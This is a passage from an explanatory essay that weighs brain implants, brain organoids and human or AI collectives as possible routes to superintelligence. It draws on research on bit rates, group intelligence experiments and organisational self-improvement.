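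These gains are very large for someone who cannot move, but they only bring users up to the ordinary human level. According to Fortune (2024), Musk predicted in August 2024 that an implant user would outperform a professional video-game player within a year or two. The results from January 2026 roughly match an average person with a mouse, and even beating a professional player through faster reactions would not have shown better reasoning. Musk also guessed that the rate might reach a million bits per second within five years, about 100,000 times the present rate.

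Speech decoding has advanced quickly too. In *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis*, Nicholas Card and colleagues (2024) describe a system for a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. It identified 97.5% of the words he tried to say, from a vocabulary of 125,000, and let him communicate at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of the speed of normal conversation. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that Neuralink has since turned a patient's imagined speech into audible words in the voice the patient had before the illness. Neuralink has not yet published peer-reviewed results.

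The people in these trials had lost movement or speech, so the results cannot show whether an implant would help a healthy person think. The closest evidence is on memory. *Developing a Hippocampal Neural Prosthetic to Facilitate Human Memory Encoding and Recall* (Hampson et al., 2018) reports a study of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. Stimulating it with patterns based on each patient's own brain activity improved their scores on memory tests by about 35%. But epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have partly repaired impaired memory rather than improved healthy memory.

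Merge Labs hopes to reach far more of the brain with less surgery. Its first idea is to combine ultrasound, which can pass through many centimetres of tissue, with proteins that make the activity of neurons easier to detect. Norman gives the resolution as 100 microns. A cube that wide would hold about 16 neurons, judging by the sample of human cortex that researchers mapped after epilepsy surgery. The proteins would probably have to come from a gene therapy, and Core Memory notes that no existing therapy could spread widely enough across the brain. Blania expects the work to take many years.

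### Ten bits per second

Even a perfect implant might not make a person much faster. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2025) estimates that human behaviour runs at about ten bits per second. For example, a fast typist produces 120 five-character words a minute, or ten characters a second. English carries only about one bit per character, because readers can often guess the next letter, so the typist produces about ten bits per second. Zheng and Meister find roughly similar rates for speech, video games and memory contests, while the senses take in about a billion bits per second.

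Zheng and Meister infer that the brain is slow, and that Musk could communicate with a computer just as well by telephone. The investment firm Social Capital uses the same two figures to argue the opposite, that people need an upgrade. An implant would help if the mouth and fingers were the slow part, but not if the slow part was deciding what to say or do next. The memory contests support Zheng and Meister's view, since people memorise cards and digits slowly even though their hands have little to do.

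| Channel | Approximate bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech implant at 32 words a minute | 3 |
| Neuralink's faster users moving a cursor | 8 to just over 10 |
| Able-bodied person with a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Typing at 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Speaking at 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Musk's forecast for implants by about 2029 | 1,000,000 |
| Human retina, taking in images | Nearly 10,000,000 |

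The speech and typing rates assume one bit per character, whereas the cursor rates count choices among targets, so the comparison is rough.

In *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*, Britton Sauerbrei and J. Andrew Pruszynski (2025) object that the estimate leaves out the fast, mostly unconscious control of movement. Someone walking over rough ground, for example, constantly adjusts many muscles. An implant might tap some of this capacity for controlling the body, but nobody has shown that people could use it to reason.

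Behaviour is also a poor measure of thought. A mathematician might work for a month to decide whether a conjecture is true, and the answer would be a single bit. This suggests that the brain does more than its output shows, but it also weakens the case for a faster channel. At 120 words a minute, an author could type a 100,000-word book in about 14 hours, but writing one takes much longer because the author has to think of the words.

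A faster connection would help most when a person and a machine had to exchange many small messages. One of Bostrom's readers gave the example of very fast chess, in which a computer could check each move as the player thought of it. But if a scientist spent a tenth of the working day typing and reading, an implant that made both instantaneous would speed up the work by only about 11%.

### Implants and lab-grown brain tissue

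If the limit is inside the brain, another option is to add brain tissue. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares implants with brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. It uses a theoretical model and includes no experiments.

In the model, implants and organoids can both add unlimited processing capacity. But Kitamura assumes that a decision is authentically the user's own only if living brain tissue makes it, and that a brain cannot exchange more information with a machine than it can process. The user's capacity for authentic decisions is therefore limited, however powerful the machine becomes. An organoid raises this limit but risks changing the user's identity.

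Kitamura also assumes that AI ability grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kt), where t is time and k is the growth rate. AI overtakes the unaided brain first and the implant user later. If the implant user's ceiling is c times the capacity of an unaided brain, the delay between the two is

delay = ln(c) / k.

If AI ability doubled every year and an implant could raise its user's ability to at most ten times the unaided level, the implant would keep its user ahead for about 3.3 years. Raising that limit to a hundred times would extend the lead to only 6.6 years.

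Kitamura concludes that interfaces alone cannot keep up with AI and that combining an implant with an organoid would do better. This conclusion follows from Kitamura's assumptions, and nobody has yet shown that an attached organoid makes a person cleverer. The ceiling limits the person's share of the decisions, not the power of the whole system. The machine part could still become superintelligent, but that would be the AI route, not a separate one. An organoid would be a more independent backup because it adds biological tissue instead of a computer, though it is closer to cognitive enhancement than to an interface.

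### What groups gain and lose

Organisations avoid the limits of a single brain by using many. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues in *Collective Thinking* that no single person created science, mathematics or Wikipedia. A collective superintelligence would extend this kind of collaboration much further.

Groups can gain by pooling judgements as well as by dividing work. If one person has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority of three such people has a 65% chance, and a majority of 101 has a 98% chance. These figures hold only if the voters' errors are independent. If all 101 relied on the same misleading report, the majority would do no better than one of them. A vote also can't produce an idea that none of the voters has had.

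Communication gets harder as a group grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk, and a thousand people form 499,500. Managers reduce the number of conversations, but information gets lost as it passes between layers of management. If each layer passed on 80% of what mattered, only 26% would survive six layers. The person at the top can communicate no faster than anyone else. At ten bits per second, an eight-hour day allows 288,000 bits, or about 58,000 words of English.

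An organisation's members also have their own interests. A manager may hide bad news to protect a budget, and two departments may compete when they should cooperate. Better technology does not remove these motives. *Big Mind* (Mulgan, 2017), a book about collective intelligence, discusses why smart technologies do not automatically lead to smart results.

### Evidence on group intelligence

Psychologists have tested whether some groups are generally more intelligent than others, as some individuals are. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people a range of tasks in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others. The members' average intelligence was only weakly related to the group's score. Groups scored higher when their members shared speaking turns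 more equally and were better at reading other people's emotions.

This suggested that organisations could become much cleverer without cleverer members. *Smart Groups of Smart People* (Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, 2017) found almost the reverse. In three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and turn-taking made no clear difference. *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Christoph Riedl and colleagues, 2021) combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted that factor better than their individual skill did.

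The later analysis is much larger, so good collaboration probably does matter. But the studies compared ordinary small groups doing short tasks, so they don't show how much better the best possible organisation could be than the best existing one.

Making a group larger helps little with a problem that is hard to divide. In 1999 more than 50,000 people voted over the internet on moves against Garry Kasparov, then the world's top chess player. The crowd played far better than its average member could have, but Kasparov won.

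Some writers nevertheless consider collective superintelligence the most promising route, ahead of biological enhancement, brain implants and emulation. They argue that an enterprise could have a mind of its own because members of a group can share intentions. *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of a talk by the economist Glen Weyl, describes religions, corporations, markets and democracies as "the real superintelligences", which already surround us. Weyl would build on them to create a global superintelligence that includes people, machines and the environment.

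This route has the advantage of needing no single breakthrough, since organisations already work and people already know ways to improve them. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence depends on how well a system performs, so whether a company has a mind matters less. Present institutions don't meet that definition, so Weyl's claim that they are already superintelligent relies on a looser one.

### Whether companies can keep improving themselves

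A company that was good at improving companies might improve itself, then use its new ability to improve itself again. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* gives a reason to doubt a related idea, that improvements accumulate as companies compete and found new ones. New companies do not closely resemble the ones that founded them, because much of a company's character comes from a few important people, whom nobody can copy. Improvements therefore fade. If each new company kept 80% of what made its parent successful, only 41% would remain after four generations and 11% after ten.

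The human workforce also limits improvement within one company. Managers can change rules, incentives and office layout, but they cannot redesign employees' brains. Once people are working together as well as they can, further reorganisation achieves little.

A defender can reply that a company can improve without reproducing. It can try a new method, keep it if it works, and write it down for future staff. Other companies can copy the method without having to copy the people who invented it. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues arranged for consultants to introduce standard management practices at Indian textile plants, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year.

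The experiment shows that organisations can pass on useful knowledge fairly accurately. But the plants were adopting methods that other firms already used, which is easier than repeatedly inventing better ones. Ramez Naam's example of Intel is closer to repeated self-improvement, and growth slowed in that case. Companies can also hire cleverer people or buy better software. If those people were genetically enhanced or the software was AI, most of the gain would come from another route.

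### Organisations of AI agents

Replacing most employees with AI agents, as in Google DeepMind's pathway through collectives, would remove several of these limits. Engineers could copy a successful team exactly, so later generations would lose nothing. Engineers could also change the agents as well as the rules they work under. The agents need not seek promotion.

Exact copies of an AI model share its mistakes, so a unanimous vote by a thousand of them may be no more reliable than one copy's answer. Developers could use different models, but models trained on similar data may still make similar errors. Copying also does not guarantee cooperation, since copies with different instructions can have conflicting goals.

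An organisation of this kind would not be a backup if AI failed completely, but if AI only stalled partway, good ways of dividing work and checking results might still add something distinct from the agents' own ability.

Mixed groups of people and AI depend less on the AI being able to do everything, because people can fill the gaps. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where people outperformed the AI and to hurt where the AI outperformed people. The systems in those experiments are now old, and better training might teach people when to trust an AI. But the results suggest that mixed organisations would be most useful if AI had a lasting weakness that people did not share.

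If AI could not do even that much, only organisations of people using ordinary software would remain. Most failures of the other routes would not affect these organisations, but their members would still communicate at about ten bits per second.
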